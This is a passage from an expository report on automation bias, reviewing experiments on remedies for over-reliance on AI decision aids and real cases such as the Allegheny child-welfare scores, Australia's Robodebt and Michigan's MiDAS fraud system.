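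Frequent errors in an experiment may also change how people behave. Participants who notice several bad recommendations in an hour are likely to become suspicious, as Manzey's students did after a single failure. Doctors who have used an aid for months without catching a mistake may check it less. Laboratory studies could therefore overstate how often harm occurs but understate how readily people accept a rare error.

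The lack of consequences is harder to allow for. A doctor who knows that a case is fictitious may not bother to check the advice, or may check it more carefully than usual because researchers are watching. The setting also removes things that help people catch mistakes. The pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment had no clinical history and no other views of the tissue, either of which might have contradicted the network. In a hospital, a second reader or a further test would often check a diagnosis before an error harmed anyone, though the second reader may see the same AI output.

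## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

A remedy for over-reliance should lead people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more correct advice or losing the time the aid was supposed to save.

### Commenting on the user's own solution

In the flight-planning experiment, some pilots who saw a poor suggestion early went on to choose it. Members of the same research group later tried the reverse order, in which the person solves the problem and the system, called a critic, then comments on the solution. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) contrasts critics with ordinary expert systems, which take a description of the problem and produce a solution. A critic takes both the description and the user's partial or finished solution, and comments on what seems wrong with that solution.

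Irandoust argued that critics suit tasks for which nobody can write down complete knowledge. For example, a critic with a single rule about flying close to storms could flag a route between two storms, even if it could not plan a route. Some critics work out their own solution and comment on how the user's differs, so a flaw in their model is more likely to affect the comments.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critic with medical technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood. One group worked on four cases with the critic, and the other worked on the same cases with no decision support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed much less often across the four cases (p < .000005).

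The system's knowledge was not fully adequate for one case. The technologists with the critic tended to do better even on that case, although Guerlain and colleagues described this only as a trend. They suggested that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning, while the computer can still catch their mistakes.

The trial is good evidence that the critic helped, with no sign that it did harm where its knowledge was inadequate. The trial can't show that critiquing is safer than recommending, because no group received the system's own answer first. A single case also provides little evidence of how people cope with a flawed critic. They might, for example, take a lack of criticism as confirmation that their solution is right, which could lead to omission errors. Critiquing also saves little work, since the user still has to solve every case.

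### Making people think before they accept advice

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick judgment at the moment of decision. Doctors use versions of it, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the pictures. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

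Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, in the forcing designs, had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row is inferred from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
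| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (inferred) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. When the AI was right, forcing seems to have lowered that share by about five percentage points. These effects nearly cancelled out, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in overall performance between forcing and showing the suggestion immediately. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI, which would have made 75% of their answers right.

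If these rates held for other aids, forcing would improve accuracy only when the aid was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an aid that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by two to three points. Forcing could still be worthwhile with that aid if accepting wrong advice did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. These estimates are rough because the inferred five-point loss could be due to chance.

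The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding before seeing the advice works better than the other two. In the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, doctors who decided first often kept a wrong diagnosis when the aid was right, which suggests that deciding first can have a substantial drawback.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a design protects people from bad advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies forcing to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance and trust.

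Buçinca and colleagues also reported that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose both ingredients correctly rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. The two groups differed less in choosing which ingredient to remove, where they gained 21 and 17 points respectively.

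### Explanations and evidence

In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an aid's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Designers had hoped that explanations would help people notice faulty reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely work through an explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign of competence. Their own study can't test this, because everyone who saw the AI's suggestion also saw an explanation.

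Other research treats over-reliance as a choice about effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, a user has little reason to check it. For example, a route planner could give a paragraph on why the ferry is quickest, or show the timetable with the last departure marked. The paragraph may convince a driver even if the last boat has gone, which the driver could see at a glance from the timetable.

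*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of assistance for people checking facts. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, built an AI system that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict on whether a sentence was accurate. They showed different groups of online workers different parts of this output. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the system's confidence was low and its verdict was right only about 60% of the time. "Better" and "worse" mean significantly better or worse than people working unaided.

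| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) | No clear effect (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided) |
| Verdict | Better | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (84% with confidence, 86% without) | Worse |

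Only the quotations with search results significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. But when the AI was right, people who also saw the reasoning and verdict did five to seven points better than those who saw only the quotations and search results. With a more accurate aid, that advantage could outweigh the harm from wrong verdicts.

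The quotations may also have been sound in many cases where the verdict was wrong, because Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was misleading. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can resist bad evidence. The doctors who used CORA were readily persuaded by sources that seemed to support a wrong answer.

In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were unaided. An organisation that tests an aid on newcomers may therefore choose a display that later becomes useless or harmful.

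In *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger proposed a similar approach, in which the system withholds its recommendation but still explains its reasoning. A bank employee considering a loan might see similar past applications, or the details that most influenced the system's decision. They also suggested showing the smallest change that would reverse that decision. That would be hard to do without revealing the decision, because an employee who sees that a higher income would have led to approval can infer that the system would refuse the loan.

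### Training, a second person and accountability

The second study in Skitka's NASA report tested several remedies at once. In it, 144 students worked on a shorter version of the simulated flights, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students in each group saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

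The training about errors was the only remedy with a significant effect. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those who only had to check and 3.84 for those told they could check. Skitka reported that the trained group did significantly better than both other groups. The published averages and their spread support the difference between 2.59 and 3.84, but the difference between 2.59 and 3.31 could plausibly be due to chance.

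Even after training, students followed 43% of the wrong directives. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) also reported that training had no effect on omission errors. One possible reason is that a directive gives people an occasion to remember the warning, whereas nothing prompts them when the aid is silent. Skitka and colleagues reported only the errors students made when the aid failed, so the study doesn't show whether training made them slower or less accurate when the aid was right.

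Seeing an aid fail may reduce over-reliance more than being told about its failures. In Manzey's study, students were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after they had seen the aid fail once.

A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, students missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss only about 10% of the events. The pairs missed far more than that, so the two students must have tended to miss the same events, or one must have relied on the other to watch.

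Skitka discussed research in which people make less effort when they share responsibility. But the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which represented a co-pilot's other duties and may have left little time for the gauges. A parallel NASA study found that automation bias persisted among pilots in two-person crews. It had no pilots working alone, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped.

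Accountability has little support as a remedy, since making pilots accountable had no significant effect in the experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues.

### Showing uncertainty and disagreement

If an aid's model is only one of several equally good ones, training people to check the facts may not help, because the available facts may fit several answers. Designers could instead show how uncertain the answer is, or what the other models would have advised.

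Showing users the AI's confidence has had mixed results. Among people in the meal experiment who saw suggestions immediately, also showing the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain made no significant difference to performance. In the fact-checking experiment, adding a confidence score to the verdict was associated with over-reliance, even though the scores were fairly accurate and the researchers had explained them. Participants in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments seemed to ignore a similar score. However, accuracy ratings improved doctors' diagnostic scores in the 2026 trial of advice from ChatGPT-5.1.

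In the fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues ran their system 50 times on each sentence. The confidence score was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict, so it measured disagreement among the runs. But because all the runs came from one model, they could all give the same verdict on a sentence that an equally accurate, separately trained model would have judged differently.

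Jain and colleagues also showed some people two opposing arguments from the system, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. This did not cause over-reliance, but it did not help either, even when the system's usual verdict was right. Perhaps people ignored both arguments. Presenting both sides this way also does not show whether the evidence is balanced.

Neither display shows the answers of several separately trained models, which is the remedy suited to non-unique models. The potential benefit can be calculated for yes-or-no questions. Two models that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors would disagree on 32 cases out of 100, and each would be right in half of those. They would agree on the other 68 and be right in 64 of them.

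A user who accepted every answer the two models agreed on, and got 70% of the other cases right, would score about 86%, compared with 80% for following either model. If the user got only half of those other cases right, the display would not improve accuracy. It would still show which answers depended on the choice of model, which matters to someone who has to justify a decision to the person it affects. The calculation assumes that people accept the answers the models agree on and think carefully about the rest, and an experiment would have to test whether they do.

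### Withholding advice that may be wrong

An aid can also withhold advice that seems likely to be wrong. Designers often estimate the benefit by assuming that people will then decide as they would without an aid. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states.

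The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with an AI model that gave a separate score for each of the three conditions. For half the clinicians, the researchers replaced the model's wrong scores with a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the model's score was wrong, apart from a few right scores that the researchers withheld to make the test more realistic.

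| | No AI | Advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who received treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who did not receive treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the advice removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the missing pneumonia score to mean that the patient did not have pneumonia, although they had all confirmed that the message meant no assessment either way. Or the conditions that still had scores may have come to mind more easily. Jabbour and colleagues noted that missed treatment may do more harm than unnecessary treatment in these patients.

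This was a favourable test, because the researchers already knew which scores were wrong. A real aid would have to predict which were wrong, so it would show some wrong advice and withhold more of the correct advice. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. In an exploratory analysis, clinicians who had used decision aids at work were as accurate with the advice withheld as with no AI. They were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their experience with aids may not be the reason.

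### Dividing the cases between people and the aid

Routing goes further than withholding advice. It fully automates the cases in which the system is confident and leaves the others to people, instead of asking a person to weigh advice in every case.

An invented example shows why this could work. Suppose that in half of all cases an AI's answer is 90% likely to be right, and in the other half it is 50% likely. People who see these figures get 85% of the first half right, because they sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't, and 65% of the second half, for an average of 75%. If the AI decides the first half alone and people decide the second, the average rises to 77.5%.

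Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this choice with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of the chance of various diseases, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged the radiologists' answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

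The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their average performance. Their performance improved when the AI's predictions were confident and worsened when they were uncertain. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their performance, so the radiologists had useful information to add to the AI's estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimates as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The first mistake alone would still have left them better off with advice than without it, but the second can make advice harmful. The researchers calculated from these results that the best policy would send most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, but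 they did not test that policy on new cases.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) report a fact-checking experiment. They first measured how often people correctly judged a statement true or false after seeing different probabilities from an AI. They used the results to predict how accurate five policies would be, then tested all five. Their registered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), was for 2,000 participants to each assess eight claims under each policy.

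| AI confident | AI uncertain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides | Person decides with AI's probability | Most accurate policy |
| AI decides | Person decides alone | Not distinguishable from the policy above |
| Person decides with AI's probability | Person decides with AI's probability | Most accurate without automation |
| Person decides with a three-level signal | Person decides with a three-level signal | Not distinguishable from the policy above |
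| Person decides alone | Person decides alone | Significantly worse than with AI's probability |

The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Routing did better than having the AI advise on every case, and once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about, advice on the rest added almost nothing. People put in less effort when they saw a confident probability, but the drop was too small to make hiding the number better.

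The participants gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight, and their main error was to overestimate how much they knew themselves. In both this experiment and the radiology study, giving advice on every case fell short largely because people made too little use of the advice when the AI was confident. A remedy that made them more sceptical of the AI would probably have made this worse.

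Jain and colleagues also tested routing the cases where their system was least confident to people, using 1,918 sentences from an AI's answers. The system alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the majority vote of several people was correct on 80.6%. But people did better than the system on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, and giving them those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations.

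Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the workers with quotations took part in a later round than those without. In a still later round, routing reached 90.3% with unaided workers. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so routing probably looks slightly better than it would on new sentences.

When the system is confidently wrong, routing lets the error through because nobody sees the case. The published figures imply that the system was wrong about roughly 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, took effect unchecked. Routing was still more accurate than people alone, but it protects only against errors that the system's confidence score can predict.

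A rule that uses the flight planner's own confidence to decide when to ask a pilot has a serious limitation if the planner's model is incomplete or inappropriate. Such a rule would have sent the aircraft between the two storms without asking a pilot, because the planner treated its forecasts as certain.

The benefit of routing also depends on how good the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues ran their fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. They estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would send far fewer statements to people, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.

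## Records and investigations of systems in use

Unlike most researchers running experiments, organisations that use a decision aid often don't know which advice was wrong, so their records seldom show how staff responded to its mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave child-welfare staff some wrong risk scores.

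### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Workers at the county's hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. Two models used county records, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history, to estimate the chance that the county would remove each child from home or that someone would report the child again. The screen showed the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen also labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", although a worker could still close it without an investigation if a supervisor agreed.

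Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, including for parts of a family's welfare history, so the models scored some families on false information. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores workers should have seen and found that most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The exceptions created a natural experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately, in which workers saw similar scores for families whose recalculated scores were quite different.

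| Cases after the county introduced the tool | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers overrode the label in 43% of the cases where it was a mistake, compared with 34% of all labelled cases, but they still investigated more than half of the families that should not have been labelled. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a high score is not the only reason to investigate.

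Workers coped better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. Among families that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated those with high and low displayed scores at about the same rate, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, workers' decisions differed clearly only in the highest band. Workers seem to have avoided more omission errors than commission errors. One reason may be that they needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label, which made a mistaken label harder to reject than a low score.

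Workers made some use of the tool. After it was introduced, they still investigated about 45% of cases, but they chose different ones. Among families whose recalculated scores called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Home visits gave some support to the workers' judgment. Among the families they visited with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and to 15% of the others.

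De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the results with county staff and identified several likely reasons for them. Workers heard the call and could look up the family's records, which showed the correct welfare history even when the models had received zeros. They had time to do so, and they had learned the job before the score was introduced. The screen did not show which facts had gone into the score. Showing them might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they did not need to open the original records.

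The workers were well placed to catch errors, because the fault affected the models' information but not their own. If the county's records had been wrong too, the workers would have had only the call to check the score against. Newer workers who had never done the job without a score might also have caught fewer errors.

There are two reasons for caution. First, a "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the models should have calculated, and even the correct score could have been a poor guide to a child's safety. Second, the recalculation used later records, in which details such as the suspected perpetrator could have changed. If an investigation changed the records, the recalculated score might agree with the decision to investigate partly because of that decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes mattered less than the false zeros.

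### Overrides that did worse than the algorithm

The hotline workers overrode faulty scores more often than correct ones, but that doesn't show that their overrides would have improved on a working tool. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges in an American city improved on an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations about releasing defendants before trial.

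Decisions to jail or release defendants are hard to score because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to account for the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness.

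A single policy on overrides would therefore suit some judges and not others. A court that banned overrides would lose the benefit of those made by the best tenth of judges. To let only those judges override, it would need to identify them from past decisions, which would be difficult for judges with short records.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work and let managers hire against its recommendations. In an early version of the paper, they estimated that testing made new workers stay in the job about 15% longer. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule the test more often ended up with worse hires on average. Hoffman and colleagues took this as a sign that the managers were biased or mistaken rather than better informed than the test.

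Both results are compatible with the hotline study. A worker who sees an earlier welfare case in a family's file can tell that a score calculated as if there were none is wrong. A judge or manager who disagrees with a working algorithm usually has no such discrepancy to go on, and has to predict someone's behaviour better than the algorithm does. De-Arteaga and colleagues noted that people tend to predict behaviour less accurately than statistical models do, and that some of it is unpredictable for both. In terms of the accept-or-reject formula, people may be good at rejecting advice based on bad data but still reject too much other advice.

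### Following advice for other reasons

People may also follow advice because departing from it could have bad consequences for them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences judges face for their decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's recommendation may expect less blame if the person commits a crime.

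If so, some compliance with wrong advice in real organisations is not automation bias. A judge could study all the evidence, privately disagree with the recommendation and still follow it. More information on the screen would not change that decision.

Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve how judges use algorithmic advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The rate of pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra compliance seems to have done little for public safety.

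Immigration officers kept following a tool after its advice had changed substantially. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, so it recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation. If they had judged each case on its merits, they would presumably have overridden many more, because the tool was now recommending detention for people it would once have recommended releasing. Supervisors also overruled more of the officers' decisions to release people, which reduced the effect of the officers' small adjustment.

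With both the hotline and immigration tools, supervisors had to take part in some decisions. Their involvement can prevent careless overrides, but it also makes justified ones harder, especially if the supervisor relies on the same tool.

### Robodebt and the assumption of steady income

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt system to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their wages. The system was based on the assumption that people on benefits earned a steady income, but many did not. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

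Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of people involved in the scheme, the system divided a person's annual wages equally among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each. If the average was higher, the system treated the person as having under-reported and sent a request for evidence to the contrary. A person who did not provide it received a demand for repayment.

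This could create a debt for someone who had reported everything correctly. Suppose a casual worker is on an employer's books all year but works only in the first half, earning A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. In the second half they earn nothing, report no earnings and receive a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The rules reduce this benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight.

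The worker's annual income is A$26,000, so the system assigns them A$1,000 in every fortnight. At that income, the benefit would be lower by:

.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 450

The system therefore treats A$450 of each payment as an overpayment. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850, and a 10% recovery fee, which the real system often added, would bring it to A$6,435. The annual income in the calculation is correct, so the false debt comes entirely from the assumption about when the worker earned that income.

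The assumption failed for predictable groups, such as students. An expert who had reported to the official inquiry pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the academic and tax years do not coincide, so a student's earnings can differ greatly between the two halves of a tax year. Averaging could also favour a person by understating what they had earned while on benefits.

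### The checks that Robodebt removed

The government had compared benefit records with tax data since 2004, and the matching process did not change when Robodebt began. In his report as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, described what staff had previously done with the results:

- They chose which cases to pursue. The matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that seemed most likely to involve incorrect reporting.
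- They could use legal powers to get wage records from employers. Under the new system, people had to find their own evidence, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier.
- They talked to people. During a transitional year from July 2015, everyone who responded to a letter spoke to an officer, who could listen to their explanation and enter the right figures. When the department introduced the fully automated version in September 2016, people had to enter the figures online. The first letters didn't even include the compliance team's phone number.

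The department expected to pursue about 783,000 cases in 2016–17, 39 times the roughly 20,000 that staff had investigated in a year. Glenn found that about 20% of people contacted had no debt, much the same share as under the manual process. Even with the share unchanged at 20%, automation would have raised the number of people who had to clear themselves from about 4,000 a year to more than 150,000.

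That 20% also doesn't measure how often the final debts were wrong, because it counts people who resolved the matter by contacting the department. Someone who never saw the letter, or couldn't find old payslips, could receive a false debt that nobody counted as a mistake.

Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made each decision. By that standard, the false debt in the example would count as accurate if the worker didn't reply. But he recognised that averaging could overstate the debts of people with irregular incomes, and recommended that the letters explain this.

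The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman's investigation. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission, she had failed to tell his office about legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found that another official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. Robodebt's critics therefore faced deliberate concealment as well as a flawed model, and changing the software alone would not have prevented the concealment.

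### A person in the process, but little to decide

From February 2017, a successor programme assigned an officer to cases where the person had not replied to the letter. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), from a lawsuit brought by Deanna Amato, a former student, shows that the officer could decide little.

Amato worked at a café during the 2011–12 tax year. She began full-time study in February 2012 and became eligible for a student benefit in March. She reported her fortnightly earnings from then until late June and received her first payment in June. In 2017, the department sent letters about these payments to an address she had left three years earlier.

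In February 2018 an officer averaged a woman's annual earnings of A$24,811 to about A$950 a fortnight and obtained a provisional debt. An officer phoned her twice, on consecutive days, and left messages. Less than an hour after the second call, an officer decided to apply the averaged figure.

Under the instructions, officers had to look for anything in the department's records that might explain the discrepancy. But they couldn't use the fortnightly income a person had originally reported unless they verified it by talking to that person. If they couldn't reach the person, they had to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough to establish a debt.

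Calling this automation bias would be misleading, because an officer could have carefully examined the figures in the department's records that contradicted the average and still have been required to use the average. In 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law, and the government later agreed to repay the money it had recovered through averaging.

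### MiDAS, with and without staff

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a computer system it used to find and penalise fraud. *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, a federal court opinion, describes how the system spread a claimant's income for a quarter evenly across its weeks. Someone who lost a job halfway through the quarter could therefore appear to have earned undeclared wages while claiming benefits.

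According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire and made a finding of fraud if no answer arrived within 10 to 14 days. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant denied having given false information on purpose. MiDAS had no way to determine intent, which distinguishes fraud from an honest mistake.

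It could then issue the finding, demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and take the money from tax refunds and wages. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, owed a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095 after a questionnaire on her online account went unanswered.

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the findings it had made since October 2013. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed:

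| | Decided by the computer | Started by the computer, then sent to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (calculated) | About 34,200 | About 9,900 |

News reports often give a higher figure. For example, Michigan Public's *Unemployment agency official reassigned after thousands wrongly accused of fraud* (2017) reported an error rate of 93%. That rate came from an earlier review of about 22,000 automated cases, in which the agency upheld 1,462 findings. The final review covered nearly twice as many cases.

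A reversal meant only that the fraud finding did not stand. In most reversed cases, the agency concluded that claimants had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 85% therefore measures unsupported accusations of fraud, not the share of people who owed nothing.

### How much the staff helped

Findings were about half as likely to be reversed when an investigator had been involved, but this doesn't show that investigators halved the error rate, because the two groups of cases were different to begin with. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases with staff involvement as also involving contact with the claimant, so claimants who had never seen the questionnaire were probably more common among the automated cases.

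The review also included only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, so it would have left out any accusation that an investigator examined and dropped. The investigators could therefore have helped much more than the table suggests, or not at all.

Suppose the computer sent investigators 100 accusations, of which 85 were false, the same share as in the automated cases. If the investigators kept all 15 correct accusations and dropped 73 of the false ones, 12 of the remaining 27 would be false, or 44%. They would have caught 86% of the computer's mistakes. But if only 44 of the 100 accusations were false and the investigators approved them all, 44% of the approved accusations would also be false. To tell which explanation was right, the agency would have needed to count the accusations that investigators dropped or assign cases to investigators at random.

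The evidence about errors that staff failed to catch is better. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals among the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement that the agency reviewed that year. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed for this purpose. Averaging thus accounted for reversals in about a third of the cases reviewed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages. Employers often failed to do so, so some of the claimants may have worked in the weeks in question.

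Staff had little reason to catch this error, because averaging was agency policy and they decided cases with the same rules as the computer. Staff had also been reluctant to find fraud because they thought such a finding was too harsh on claimants. This reluctance might have protected some people from false accusations, but a consulting firm had advised the agency to change that culture.

Even the distinction between the two groups is uncertain. In one claimant's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the court noted that the system had marked the decisions as automatic and had completed successive steps within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

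### Errors that nobody contested

Appeals would have revealed only a small part of the problem to Michigan. Only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, about 7%, went through the appeals process. The agency reversed roughly 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Some people did not learn of the accusation in time to appeal because the notices went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked.

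A low rate of complaints or successful appeals is weak evidence that an automated system works, because the people best placed to notice an error may not know that a decision was made or may lack the records to challenge it. In Australia, complaints to the department amounted to less than 1% of the letters it had sent by February 2017.

Official investigations have the opposite bias, because governments seldom investigate systems that work well. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, writes that fraud-detection algorithms have led agencies around the world to accuse thousands of people wrongly. Such cases show how much harm an automated system can do, but not what share of automated systems fail, or whether staff with the same rules and workload would have done better. Allegheny County was unusual in disclosing its system's faults. De-Arteaga and colleagues remarked that such faults are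 common, but that organisations are rarely open about them.

### Requiring human involvement by law

After MiDAS, Michigan prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The ban would stop a system from issuing accusations overnight with nobody involved. It wouldn't necessarily have prevented the false findings that staff made using the agency's own averaging rule, or the debt that an officer assigned to Amato.

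The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) focused on making automated decisions easier to challenge. It recommended that agencies tell the public when they use automation, explain in plain language how it works, give people a clear way to seek a review, and release the rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider an official body to audit such systems. Outside experts who saw the averaging rule could have identified the problem without waiting for people to contest their debts.

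Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk systems to make it possible for the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. The requirement was originally due to apply to uses such as hiring and public benefits in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027.
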